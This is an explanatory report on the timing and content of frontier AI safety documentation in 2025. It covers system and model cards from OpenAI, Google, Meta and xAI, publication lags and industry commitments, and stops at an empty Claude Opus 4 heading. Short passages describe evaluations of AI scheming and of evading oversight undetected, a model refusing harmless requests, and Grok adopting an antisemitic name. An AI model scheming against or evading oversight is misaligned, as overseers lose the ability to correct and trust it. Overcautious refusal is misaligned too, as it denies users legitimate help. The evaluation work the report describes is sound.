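# Whether public safety documentation for frontier AI models declined in 2025 or moved elsewhere

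## What safety documents developers published before 2025

When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a new AI model, it usually publishes a document describing the safety tests it ran, what went wrong in them and what safeguards it added. OpenAI and Anthropic call this document a system card and Google calls it a model card, but developers use the two names almost interchangeably. Before 2025, it was the main place where outsiders could find out how good a model was at hacking, or how easily a persistent user could persuade it to give dangerous advice.

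In 2025 several leading developers released models with late or short model cards, or with none. Over the same months, developers, independent testers and governments published more safety documents of other kinds. Judging whether the information disappeared or moved requires knowing how much was public before 2025.

### Cards, frameworks and tests

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) traces the model card to a 2018 proposal for a short, readable document that explains what a machine-learning model is for and how to use it responsibly. Meta later argued that documentation should cover the whole system, because risk comes from the data, the model and the product together. No common format emerged. Microsoft publishes "transparency notes" that do a similar job, and Meta has a library of 22 system cards, many of which explain how Facebook and Instagram choose what to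 show people and have little to do with weapons or cyberattacks.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example by coaching a novice through making a biological weapon, breaking into computers, or acting against its developer's intent. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Outsiders can hardly tell whether a company followed its framework unless its cards include the test results.

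### The GPT-4o card

By the end of 2024, OpenAI was regularly publishing system cards. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists them for GPT-4, GPT-4 with vision, the image generator DALL-E 3, GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published on 8 August 2024, is a good example of a thorough one. GPT-4o accepts text, images and sound and can reply in speech. Its voice capability was new.

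OpenAI first described the training data in general terms: public web pages, code, mathematics, images, audio and video, plus material from partners such as Shutterstock. It then described its external red teaming, in which outsiders deliberately try to make a model misbehave. More than 100 people, who together spoke 45 languages, did this from early March to late June 2024. Ten started on early versions of the model, and 65 worked on near-final versions in the iPhone app. OpenAI turned much of what they produced into repeatable tests.

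The GPT-4o system card disclosed some unflattering results. On rare occasions during testing, the model had answered in an imitation of the user's own voice without being asked. To prevent this, OpenAI trained the model on a few preset voices and added a classifier that cuts off the output when the speaker doesn't match. OpenAI reported that the classifier caught every meaningful deviation in its internal tests. The card also reported that an early version of the model refused to identify a person by voice in 83% of the cases where it should have, compared with 98% for the released version. OpenAI listed unsolved problems too, such as signs that the safeguards weakened when the audio was noisy or someone interrupted.

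The dangerous-capability evaluations matter most for a comparison with 2025. The Preparedness Framework then covered four categories of risk.

| Category | What OpenAI tested | Result | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 172 tasks from hacking competitions, ten attempts at each | Solved 19% of high-school tasks, 0% of college tasks, 1% of professional tasks | Low |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Questions on making a biological threat, for people with and without the model's help; automated troubleshooting questions | Pass rates for people in a chart; 69% on the automated questions | Low |
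| Persuasion | Political articles and chatbots against articles by professional writers | No more persuasive overall, but ahead in 3 of 12 comparisons | Borderline medium |
| Autonomy | Tasks such as setting up another AI model on a cloud account | 0% over 100 trials, though it finished some substeps | Low |

The biological test was the most elaborate. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a research version of GPT-4o that it had trained never to refuse. The ordinary model refuses many such questions, so testing it alone would partly measure its refusals rather than its knowledge.

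Under the framework, a model's worst category sets its overall rating, so GPT-4o was rated medium. A score above the "high" threshold would have barred release until safeguards lowered it. Readers could therefore follow the reasoning from test to score to rating to release decision and challenge specific steps, for example by arguing that ten attempts per hacking task were too few.

Two outside organisations also contributed evaluations of GPT-4o. METR ran the model on 86 multi-step tasks and found no significant increase over GPT-4 in abilities relevant to autonomy. Apollo Research tested for the skills needed for scheming, which it defines as an AI gaming its oversight to reach a goal, and thought the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

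The GPT-4o card had shortcomings. METR and Apollo did their work after OpenAI had released the text version, so people were using GPT-4o before they could read the card. Publication lag, the number of days between the public's first access to a model and the appearance of its card, therefore existed before 2025. OpenAI also designed, ran and graded most of the tests itself. Because this is one card from one company, it is a fairer baseline for OpenAI's later cards than for Google's or Meta's.

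### What the companies had promised

OpenAI said it published the GPT-4o card in line with its voluntary commitments to the White House. Seven companies made these commitments in July 2023. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archive copy of the official fact sheet, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The sixth commitment in the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include the safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The GPT-4o card includes some information on each.

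In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. This voluntary guidance, which any developer can endorse, also calls for transparency reports on "all new significant releases". The G7 went further than the White House by asking developers to keep the reports up to date and make them clear enough for users to understand.

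The third promise came out of the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government announced that 16 companies had signed up, including Zhipu.ai from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Elon Musk's xAI. According to AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories agreed to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The document mentions public reporting on individual models only in a list of current best practices that the companies "affirm".

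What developers had committed to publish depended on which models the commitments covered. The July 2023 commitments cover models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, nearly every flagship model since then qualifies. If the frontier moves, only a model that takes the lead qualifies, and a company that never takes the lead never has to publish a report. Eight more companies joined that September, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Their text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers models that are more powerful than the company's own best. Smaller and cheaper models fall outside both versions. On a strict reading, even GPT-4o might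 have, since OpenAI described it as matching GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code while doing better at other things, but OpenAI published a system card for it anyway. The Seoul definition is a little wider, since it includes models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones.

None of these documents defines "release," and in 2025 people disputed whether a public preview or an "experimental" version counts as one.

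There is also no deadline for reports. In the preamble to the July 2023 commitments, the White House listed testing and publishing results under making products safe before the public gets them, which suggests that the report should be ready by release day. But the commitment itself gives no date, and neither does the G7 code. The Seoul commitments set a deadline only for the safety frameworks, which companies had to publish before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. A company could therefore publish a model card three months after releasing the model without breaking the wording of its commitments.

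Both texts let companies withhold some information. Under the White House text, companies report on dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and since nobody else is assigned to judge what is responsible, each company decides for itself. The exception in AGORA's copy of the Seoul text is broader. Companies may withhold anything that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the fuller version with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". So by May 2024 the signatories had already agreed that some safety information would go to governments and not to the public.

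None of these promises carried penalties. The White House commitments were also meant to apply only until regulation covered the same issues, which began to happen in August 2025.

### Decline or relocation

One reading of 2025 is decline: the public learned less. The campaign group PauseAI takes roughly this view in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a complaint about the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other reading is relocation, on which the same information, or more of it, came out in other places. There were several candidates:

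- risk reports, in which a developer argues separately from the card how large a given risk is and why its safeguards suffice;
- evaluations hubs, which are web pages where a developer shows safety scores for several models and updates them over time;
- reports by outside evaluators such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute;
- government filings, the documents that developers submit to public authorities, which may or may not become public.

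If relocation is right, a thin card may only mean that the details sit elsewhere.

Counting documents won't show whether safety documentation declined or moved elsewhere. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting scheme based on the G7 code in February 2025. It first published reports from 19 organisations, though the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* puts the initial round at 25. These reports add to the public record, but they cover organisations' general practices and policies, such as how they assess risk and report incidents. They don't show how a particular model did on a hacking test.

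The replacement test checks, item by item, whether documentation declined or moved. For each piece of information that belongs in a card but is missing from a 2025 card, such as the result of that hacking test, a reader searches every other public document about the same model. If the item is there, the reader counts the days between the model's public release and the item's publication. An item published elsewhere on release day has moved, though readers have to hunt for it. An item published four months later has also moved, but people used the model for four months without it. An item that appears nowhere is lost, however many other documents the company published that year.

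Parts of the GPT-4o card would fare very differently under this test. OpenAI summarised METR's findings in a paragraph and referred readers to METR's own report for the tasks, the human comparison and the analysis of failures, so readers would have lost little if OpenAI had cut the paragraph. Outsiders could not have replicated the biological experiment, though, because it relied on a version of the model without refusals that OpenAI had trained for research. How much outsiders can replace depends heavily on the access developers give them.

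The test can count a loss that matters little to readers, because a developer may drop an evaluation for a good reason, such as every new model scoring near the maximum. It would miss a new kind of evaluation that a company ran in 2025 and didn't disclose, because outsiders can't search for a result they don't know exists. It also registers only losses, so anything a new document contains that no earlier card did has to be weighed separately.

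A safety document's value to the public depends on four things. It has to be published, which not every government filing is. It has to be on time, which most naturally means by the day people can first use the model. Its value also depends on which risks and which version of the model it covers, and on whether the developer gives results or only mentions that it ran tests. Finally, outsiders have to be able to use it, and there may be a limit to how useful any published document can be to them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies have legitimate reasons to keep many safety details confidential, so openness alone can't justify trust. It also argues that what companies do publish rarely includes the exact conditions of a test or any way to tell whether the company softened or left out a bad result. The GPT-4o card does fairly well on test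 conditions. For the hacking tasks, it lists ten attempts, up to 30 rounds of tool use in each, and a standard set of hacking tools. But for OpenAI's own tests, readers had no way to check whether the company had softened or left out results.

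## When the 2025 safety reports came out

Much of the 2025 argument over safety documents was about timing. A company would release a model to the public, people would ask where its model card was, and the card would appear weeks later or not at all.

Google's dates are the easiest to check because Google keeps a dated change log for the Gemini API, which programmers use to access its models. For other companies' late reports, the best evidence comes from journalists, mainly *TIME* magazine's August 2025 coverage and Kahn and Nolan's (2025) *Fortune* article, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Rows marked "launch date" use the commonly cited launch day and assume that the card came out with the model, so they are less certain than the others and could be off by a day or so.

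| Release | First public access | Card published | Lag in days | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | Early February | Late February | 22 | TIME |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 24 February | 24 February | 0 | Launch date |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 27 February | 27 February | 0 | Launch date |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March | 16 April | 22 | Google |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 5 April | By 9 April | 4 at most | Launch date, press |
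| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April | None | No card | Kahn and Nolan |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April | 16 April | 0 | Kahn and Nolan |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 22 May | 22 May | 0 | Launch date |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July | 20 August | 42 | Date on the card |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google) | 1 August | 1 August | 0 | Launch date |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August | 7 August | 0 | TIME |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November | 18 November | 0 | Google for the release, launch date for the card |
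| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 24 November | 24 November | 0 | Launch date |

Nine of the 13 releases came with a card or got one within days, including all three of Anthropic's. Llama 4 counts among them because Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, had reported complaints about its card's brevity by 9 April. The 13 are the best-known releases of the year, so the share of late cards among smaller models could be quite different.

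The earliest of the late safety reports was for Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web for several minutes and then writes a report. OpenAI said it had done rigorous safety testing before the launch, and it gave some information about that testing to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, on request. OpenAI first offered the tool only on its most expensive subscription, and it published the safety report around the time it opened the tool to cheaper subscriptions.

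### Gemini 2.5 Pro, step by step

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March as a free "experimental" model. At first programmers could send it only 25 requests a day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google makes its reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in public preview* (2025). Within days Google opened it to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people by TIME's account. The company explained on X that "we want to get our most intelligent model into more people's hands asap".

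On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that a report was "forthcoming". Two days later Google began selling access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, still without a model card. In *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro*, the company announced a "public preview" with higher limits for paying developers, while the experimental version stayed free. Paying developers could make up to 2,000 requests a minute with no daily maximum, so a business could now build a product on the model.

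Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April. It ran to eight pages including the cover and contained no results from dangerous-capability evaluations. Google promised separate reports on those, "including one coming soon". TIME reported that Google updated the card on 28 April to a 17-page version that included such results. The model became generally available, Google's term for a finished and stable product, on 17 June. A full technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), came out in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025).

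The publication lag can therefore be almost anything:

| Clock starts at | Short card, 16 April | Longer card, 28 April | Technical report, late June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental release, 25 March | 22 days | 34 days | About 13 weeks |
| Paid preview, 4 April | 12 days | 24 days | About 12 weeks |
| General availability, 17 June | 62 days early | 50 days early | Two weeks or less |

The timing of Google's model card should be measured from 25 March, because the model people used that day was the one Google later described in the card. The experimental and preview versions have the same date stamp, 03-25, in Google's change log. Google ran all the performance tests in the 16 April "Preview" card on the experimental version. In a footnote to the 9 May update of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google changed the model's name from "Preview" to "Experimental (03-25)". Someone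 defending Google could measure from general availability instead, which would make the card two months early.

The length of the delay depends on what a reader wanted to know. After 22 days, readers had a rough idea of how often the model broke Google's content rules, but they had to wait until day 34 to learn whether it could help with hacking or weapons.

Google's safety framework defines "critical capability levels", beyond which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards, and sets alert thresholds well below them. In the updated model card, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of the critical levels but had reached the alert threshold for one of the cyberattack levels. Google said its models might therefore reach that level in the foreseeable future, and that it was putting in place a response plan with more frequent testing and faster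 work on safeguards. The public had been using the model for more than a month before Google published these findings.

### Late tests or late publication?

When the short card came out, Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, raised two possible explanations for the wait. Google might have released its best model before it had finished the safety tests, or it might have finished them and adopted a policy of holding back the results until the model reached all users.

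Google told Nolan and Kahn that it had done "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before the release. Its statement didn't mention the dangerous-capability tests under its safety framework, which the 16 April card lists separately. In that card, Google wrote that its evaluations and red teaming "were held prior to release", and it included the framework tests in the list that followed. In the 9 May version, it dropped the phrase about timing and moved the framework tests to their own section, where it wrote that evaluations of the older Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach the critical levels.

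All of this could mean that Google released the new model partly on the basis of tests of the old one and finished testing the new one afterwards. It could also mean that an editor reworded a paragraph. Google says it tests at intervals because its alert thresholds are meant to be low enough that a model which stays below them gives some assurance about the next one. But if the tests were unfinished in March, Google could not have put the results in a release-day card, and the 34 days were the time it took to finish testing. That would be worse than slow publishing, because Google would not have known the results itself when it released the model.

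Google documented the next version faster. It released an improved Gemini 2.5 Pro on 6 May and updated the card on 9 May, after repeating a subset of the hacking tests. But according to the change log, Google automatically moved developers on the old preview to the new one on 6 May, so for three days they were running a model that the card didn't cover.

### The "experimental" label

On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that 2.5 Pro had no card because it was an experimental release, according to TIME. She said Google releases such models in a limited way, collects feedback and improves them before the production launch, when it would publish a card about tests it had already run.

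This description doesn't fit the facts well. Google had already given the model to all its free users, so the release was not limited. A day after Doshi spoke, Google was also charging for the model, 12 days before the card came out.

The label also fits poorly with the commitments, since the White House text makes no exception for unfinished models. Gemini 2.5 Pro falls within the White House commitments whether their "current industry frontier" stays fixed at July 2023 or moves over time, because Google announced that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". A Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion of broken commitments was "inaccurate". Google does have a defence, which is that nobody had set a deadline, but it would apply equally to a model without the label.

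The "experimental" label also creates a problem under the Seoul commitments, whose signatories promised to assess a model's risks before "deploying" it. If an experimental release isn't a deployment, a company isn't bound to test the model first or expected to publish safety documentation. Google didn't claim this, and said that it had tested the model. But a company that applied this reasoning consistently could release an untested model to the whole world without breaking its promise.

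Google had been releasing experimental Gemini models since before the controversy, and its change log lists around ten before 2.5 Pro, going back to 1 August 2024. In March 2025, however, the experimental model was by many accounts the best one available, which made the missing card harder to overlook.

In the first card, Google also announced that it would publish a detailed technical report only once per model family. Bankston worried that this could leave out versions that Google later fine-tunes (trains further for a purpose such as coding), which can behave quite differently from the original model.

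### "Not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in mid-April 2025 and said it would not publish a system card for it. It explained that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering, beat it on many benchmarks.

This was accurate as a description. In its May card, Google compared GPT-4.1 with competing models, using the scores each company had reported for its own. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 scored 66.3%, against 83.3% for o3 and 83.0% for the new Gemini 2.5 Pro. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, it scored 54.6%, against 70.3% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

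If the frontier in the White House text moves as models improve, OpenAI had not committed to a report on GPT-4.1. If the frontier stays where it was in July 2023, it had, since it promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. GPT-4o is the more telling comparison, because OpenAI published a long system card for it despite the same doubt about whether the text covered it. With GPT-4.1, OpenAI seems to have moved from publishing by habit to publishing where it thought a model's rank required it.

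A model's rank is a poor guide to its risk, because a model can cross one of the thresholds in OpenAI's framework even when several other models score higher. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had passed the level at which the company would hold a model back.

OpenAI could have better defended releasing GPT-4.1 without a card by pointing to o3. It published a card for that stronger model within two days of releasing GPT-4.1, and if o3 stayed below the thresholds, GPT-4.1 probably did too. That argument covers what a model is able to do, but not how it behaves, such as how easily a user can talk it out of its instructions, because behavior depends on each model's own training. Jurinčić, whose team at the security company SplxAI tested GPT-4.1, told the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop that the team needed four to five hours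 to arrive at security instructions that worked on it. He expected many businesses to switch from GPT-4o, and the less technical ones would probably copy their old instructions without doing that work. A card would have been useful to those businesses whether or not GPT-4.1 was at the frontier. OpenAI did later include GPT-4.1 on its evaluations hub.

### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a card or any announced plan for one. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked the company eight days later whether a card existed, and got no answer. Earlier Grok models had also come out without published safety tests.

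Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" and said it broke with the practice of other major developers. He works for a competitor of xAI, but Anthropic had published its own system cards on time that year. He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results would have shown a need for more safeguards.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied on X that it was false to claim the company had done no safety testing. He wrote that xAI had run "dangerous capability evals", but he didn't say what they were or how the model had done, which left Marks's questions open. If Hendrycks was right, xAI had this information and chose not to release it, at least in July.

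Meanwhile, users were finding problems themselves. When asked for its opinion on a political subject, Grok 4 sometimes searched for what Musk had said and followed that. When asked for its surname, it searched the web and could answer "MechaHitler", a name an earlier version of Grok had used for itself in antisemitic posts that month. xAI explained both faults publicly, changed the model's standing instructions and posted the details on the code-sharing site GitHub. This disclosure was fairly quick and took place outside a model card, but it covered only faults that users had already noticed.

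xAI never joined the White House commitments, so the question of scope that arose for Google and OpenAI doesn't arise here. It did sign the Seoul commitments, though, and with them promised some transparency about how it assesses risks. Publishing nothing about its tests is hard to square with that, even with no deadline.

xAI apparently published the Grok 4 model card at least 42 days after releasing the model, but the exact delay is unclear. The card is dated 20 August, yet TIME reported on 29 August that xAI had not released any safety report for Grok 4. Either TIME missed the card or xAI posted it after the date on it.

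### The letter from British lawmakers

On 29 August, PauseAI UK released an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The press reported 60 signatories from the UK's parliaments and assemblies, including former defence secretary Des Browne and digital rights campaigner Baroness Kidron. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now has 63 signatories. Joseph Miller, the group's director, told TIME that the group was also concerned about other companies, but had picked Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

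The signatories accused Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They rejected the defence that the release was "experimental", arguing that a model "has been deployed in every meaningful sense" once anyone on the internet can use it. They wanted Google to adopt that definition of deployment, publish a timeline for the safety reports on all its future models, and state for each model which government bodies and independent testers had examined it, and when.

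The letter's general charge of secrecy was somewhat out of date. According to the letter, only a "minimal" card had appeared, a month after the release. Google published the short card 22 days after the release, and by August it had also published the longer card and the technical report.

The complaint about outside testers was stronger. Under the eighth Seoul commitment, companies agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing a model's risks. In April, Google declined to tell reporters whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Then, on 28 April, it added a mention of "third party external testers" to the model card but did not name them, and PauseAI found no names in the later reports either.

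Google answered that it was keeping all its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders do test its models. It told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro, as had a group of outside experts that included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The institute got access only after the public release on 25 March, so its work can't have informed the decision to release the model. The late access doesn't break the commitment on testing, since signatories promised to consider outside evaluations before deployment only "as appropriate".

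By the replacement test, the names of the outside testers had moved from the card to a magazine article published 157 days after the model's public release. Google did not define deployment or give a timeline in its press statement.

### Whether late cards were new

Critics in spring 2025 tended to describe a decline from an earlier standard. Bankston spoke of "a race to the bottom", and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute said standards were slipping across the industry as companies felt more pressure to be first.

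OpenAI's record before 2025 was mixed. It published GPT-4's system card on launch day in March 2023, but it released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and didn't publish the card until 8 August. That 87-day lag was about four times as long as the lag for Deep Research or Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI could argue that the card was largely about the voice features, which it had only just begun to roll out. Google later made a similar argument, counting from a later and fuller release. OpenAI's argument would have the same weakness as Google's, because the text version of GPT-4o had been out since May.

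So a card that came three weeks late in 2025 was nothing new. The GPT-4o delay drew less attention than it might have, perhaps because the card was so thorough. Early 2025 looks different because several companies fell short at once, and some gave reasons why no card was due yet, or at all.

In 2025, the releases with late or missing system or model cards were concentrated between early February and mid-April, when Deep Research, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 came out. The exception was Grok 4, which came out later and had the longest lag in the table. The next four releases in the table, two of them from Google, all had cards at launch.

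Wachter's explanation doesn't account for this very well, because competition hardly eased in the autumn, when Google and Anthropic released their flagships within a week of each other, both with cards. The lawmakers' letter can't explain all of it either, because Deep Think and GPT-5 came out before it. Embarrassment over the spring coverage may have played a part, but 13 releases are too few to tell a change of policy from a run of good months.

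Gemini 3 Pro, Google's last flagship of 2025, is the best evidence that something changed at the company. Google launched it on 18 November as a "preview", a label that could have excused a delay under Doshi's reasoning, but published the model card at launch. The model never left preview. Google shut it down on 9 March 2026 and directed users to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also a preview. If Google had waited for the finished version of Gemini 3 Pro, it would never have had to publish the card.

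## What the 2025 system cards contained

Google took much longer to publish safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro than Meta took to publish its card for Llama 4, but Google eventually gave readers far more information. It reported how many hacking challenges Gemini had solved at each difficulty level, while Meta's card still had no cyber results by November.

The most systematic comparison of the year's cards comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. In July 2025 it reviewed the documents for one leading model from each of seven developers, recording which dangerous capabilities each developer had tested, how much detail it had published and on which pages. In November it repeated the review for eight developers, adding Alibaba and replacing several models, such as o3 and Grok 3, with newer ones.

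In the table below, the Claude and Gemini columns mostly follow the companies' own cards, and the others follow the institute's tables.

| | Claude Opus 4 | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (9 May version) | Llama 4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical tests | Ten biological tests, no chemical tests of its own | Results | Results, mostly on biology | Mentioned, no results | Scores on four benchmarks |
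| Cyber tests | Results | Results | Results | Mentioned, no results | Scores on two benchmarks |
| Autonomy and AI research tests | Results | Results | Results | None | None |
| Alignment tests | About 30 pages | Only by an outside evaluator | Whether the model can evade oversight, not whether it tends to | None | Scores for deception, flattery and persuasion |
| Human baselines | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | None listed |
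| Outside testing | Named testers, few results | Named testers, with results | Unnamed testers, no results | Unnamed experts, no results | None listed |
| Decision under the safety framework | Stricter safeguards, as a precaution | A rating in each category | No critical level reached, one alert | None | None |

The other developers' documents contain little to compare. In July the institute found no dangerous-capability tests in the documents for DeepSeek's R1, xAI's Grok 3 or GLM-4 from the Chinese company Zhipu. In November it found none for R1, Zhipu's newer GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

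The institute's tables are good on substance but a little careless on detail. In July it cited pages 101–113 of the Claude Opus 4 card for Anthropic's autonomy tests, which are on pages 104–116. In November it listed eight challenges for a new hacking benchmark in Google's card. The card gives 50, though its results add up to 48. More seriously, the institute entered "yes" for Claude Opus 4 in July in the row for biological and chemical tests, although Anthropic ran no chemical tests itself.

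The yes-or-no coding also makes cards with little detail look more thorough than they are. The institute marked Meta "yes" for both weapons and cyber tests but noted that Meta gave no details. Llama 4 would tie with Gemini in those two areas if only the yeses were counted.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Kahn and Nolan reported that Bankston, the governance adviser who speculated about why Google's card was late, also called the documentation "meager". He particularly criticized the lack of results from red teaming, such as attempts to get the model to give instructions for a biological weapon.

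Google's 16 April card devoted two of its seven numbered pages to performance, with scores on 12 benchmarks next to those of five rival models. It gave only five numbers for safety, all from automated tests and all expressed as changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, Google reported that rule-breaking answers to text prompts had fallen by 3.6 percentage points. It gave no starting rate, so a reader couldn't tell whether violations had dropped from 40% to 36.4% or from 4% to 0.4%.

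Google reported "low violation rates" on the tests that inform its release decisions but gave no figures. It said the model's main safety limitations were that it sometimes refused harmless requests and could sound "preachy".

Google's updated card, dated 9 May, answered much of the criticism. About half of its 17 pages cover dangerous capabilities, and the hacking results are the most informative part. One set of challenges required the model to break into a simulated server and find a hidden piece of information. Gemini solved 75 of 76 challenges at the level of a college student, 10 of 13 at the level of a graduate student and 1 of 13 at the level of an experienced professional. On a newer benchmark of the skills that a real attack requires, such as reconnaissance and staying hidden afterwards, it solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones.

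The biological results are harder to use. Google charted scores on three public sets of multiple-choice questions and reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat earlier Gemini models on all of them. It also had experts ask the model open-ended questions. It gave no scores for these, only the experts' conclusion that the model could be detailed and accurate but didn't consistently help with the hardest steps. For chemistry, Google left expert assessment to outside testers but reported only its own internal evaluations, so the card contains no expert assessment of chemical risks.

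Google used five tasks from RE-Bench, a public benchmark, to test whether the model could do AI research. It left out two tasks that needed internet access. In the text, the model achieves roughly 10–30% of the performance of human experts. In the summary table, which Google had just recalculated, its average score is 0.73, on a scale where 1 is a good solution written by a person. The two measures differ, but the results are still hard to reconcile, and Google didn't explain how they fit together.

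Google tested Gemini for deceptive alignment, the risk that a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it. The tests measured whether the model could get around oversight undetected and whether it understood its own situation well enough to exploit it. It passed 2 of 5 stealth challenges and 2 of 11 situational awareness challenges. Google described the method in a separate paper, which the Future of Life Institute counted at 45 pages. This is a clear case of documentation moving elsewhere, since the card reports the scores and links to the method.

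Google also recalculated April's five safety numbers with what it called improved tests, and some of them changed a lot:

| Change from Gemini 1.5 Pro, in percentage points | 16 April card | 9 May card |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking answers to text prompts | -3.6 | -7.0 |
| Rule-breaking answers in other languages | -2.1 | -2.1 |
| Rule-breaking answers to images | -4.2 | -0.8 |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7 | +5.7 |
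| Following instructions safely | +12.6 | +4.3 |

Both columns compare the same March model with the same older one. Google reasonably warned that the new figures weren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards. But the improvement on images shrank to a fifth of what Google had first reported, and the improvement in following instructions shrank to a third. Readers in April could not have known how much the original figures depended on the test.

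The May card covers two versions of the model. For the newer one, released on 6 May, Google entered "N/A" in three of the four risk areas and drew its conclusions from the March model's results instead. In November, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had run their final safety tests on the version they released, but it did not say the same of Google.

### Llama 4

Meta's card for Llama 4, *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E*, is a web page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It covers two models, Scout and Maverick. Meta put the greenhouse gas emissions from training at 1,999 tons. It put the training data at about 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick.

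Meta was much less exact about Llama 4's dangerous capabilities. ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' published terms, quotes Meta naming three critical risk areas: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive), child safety and cyberattacks. According to the institute's tables, Meta wrote that it had used expert-designed tests to see whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help an attacker with such weapons, and that it had tested the model's ability to automate cyberattacks and exploit security flaws. Meta published no scores, no rating under its safety framework, and too little detail about the tests for anyone to repeat them. The institute found nothing on autonomy or alignment.

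All a reader can conclude is that Meta ran some tests and released the model, so the results presumably satisfied Meta.

Meta had published much more a year earlier. Llama 3 came with a long research paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and Meta's researchers followed it with a separate study of cyber risks, *CyberSecEval 3* (2024), which described its methods so readers could challenge its conclusions. They tested whether the largest Llama 3 model could run a phishing attack over several messages, and found it moderately persuasive, about as good as GPT-4 Turbo and the Chinese model Qwen 2. They also had people attempt offensive hacking operations with the model's help, and found no statistically significant benefit.

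The OSAI Index, which rates how open AI models are, found no research paper for Llama 4. The cyber results were also missing from the card, so this looks like a real loss under the replacement test. The loss matters more for Meta than it would for Google because anyone who accepts Meta's license can download Llama 4 and run it on their own computers. Meta can't add a filter to those copies or withdraw them if the model turns out to be more dangerous than it thought.

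Kahn and Nolan compared Llama 4's card to the first version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro card in length and detail. Google's card later grew to at least 20 pages, judging by the page references in the institute's November table, while the table's entry for Meta was as thin as it had been in July.

### Claude Opus 4

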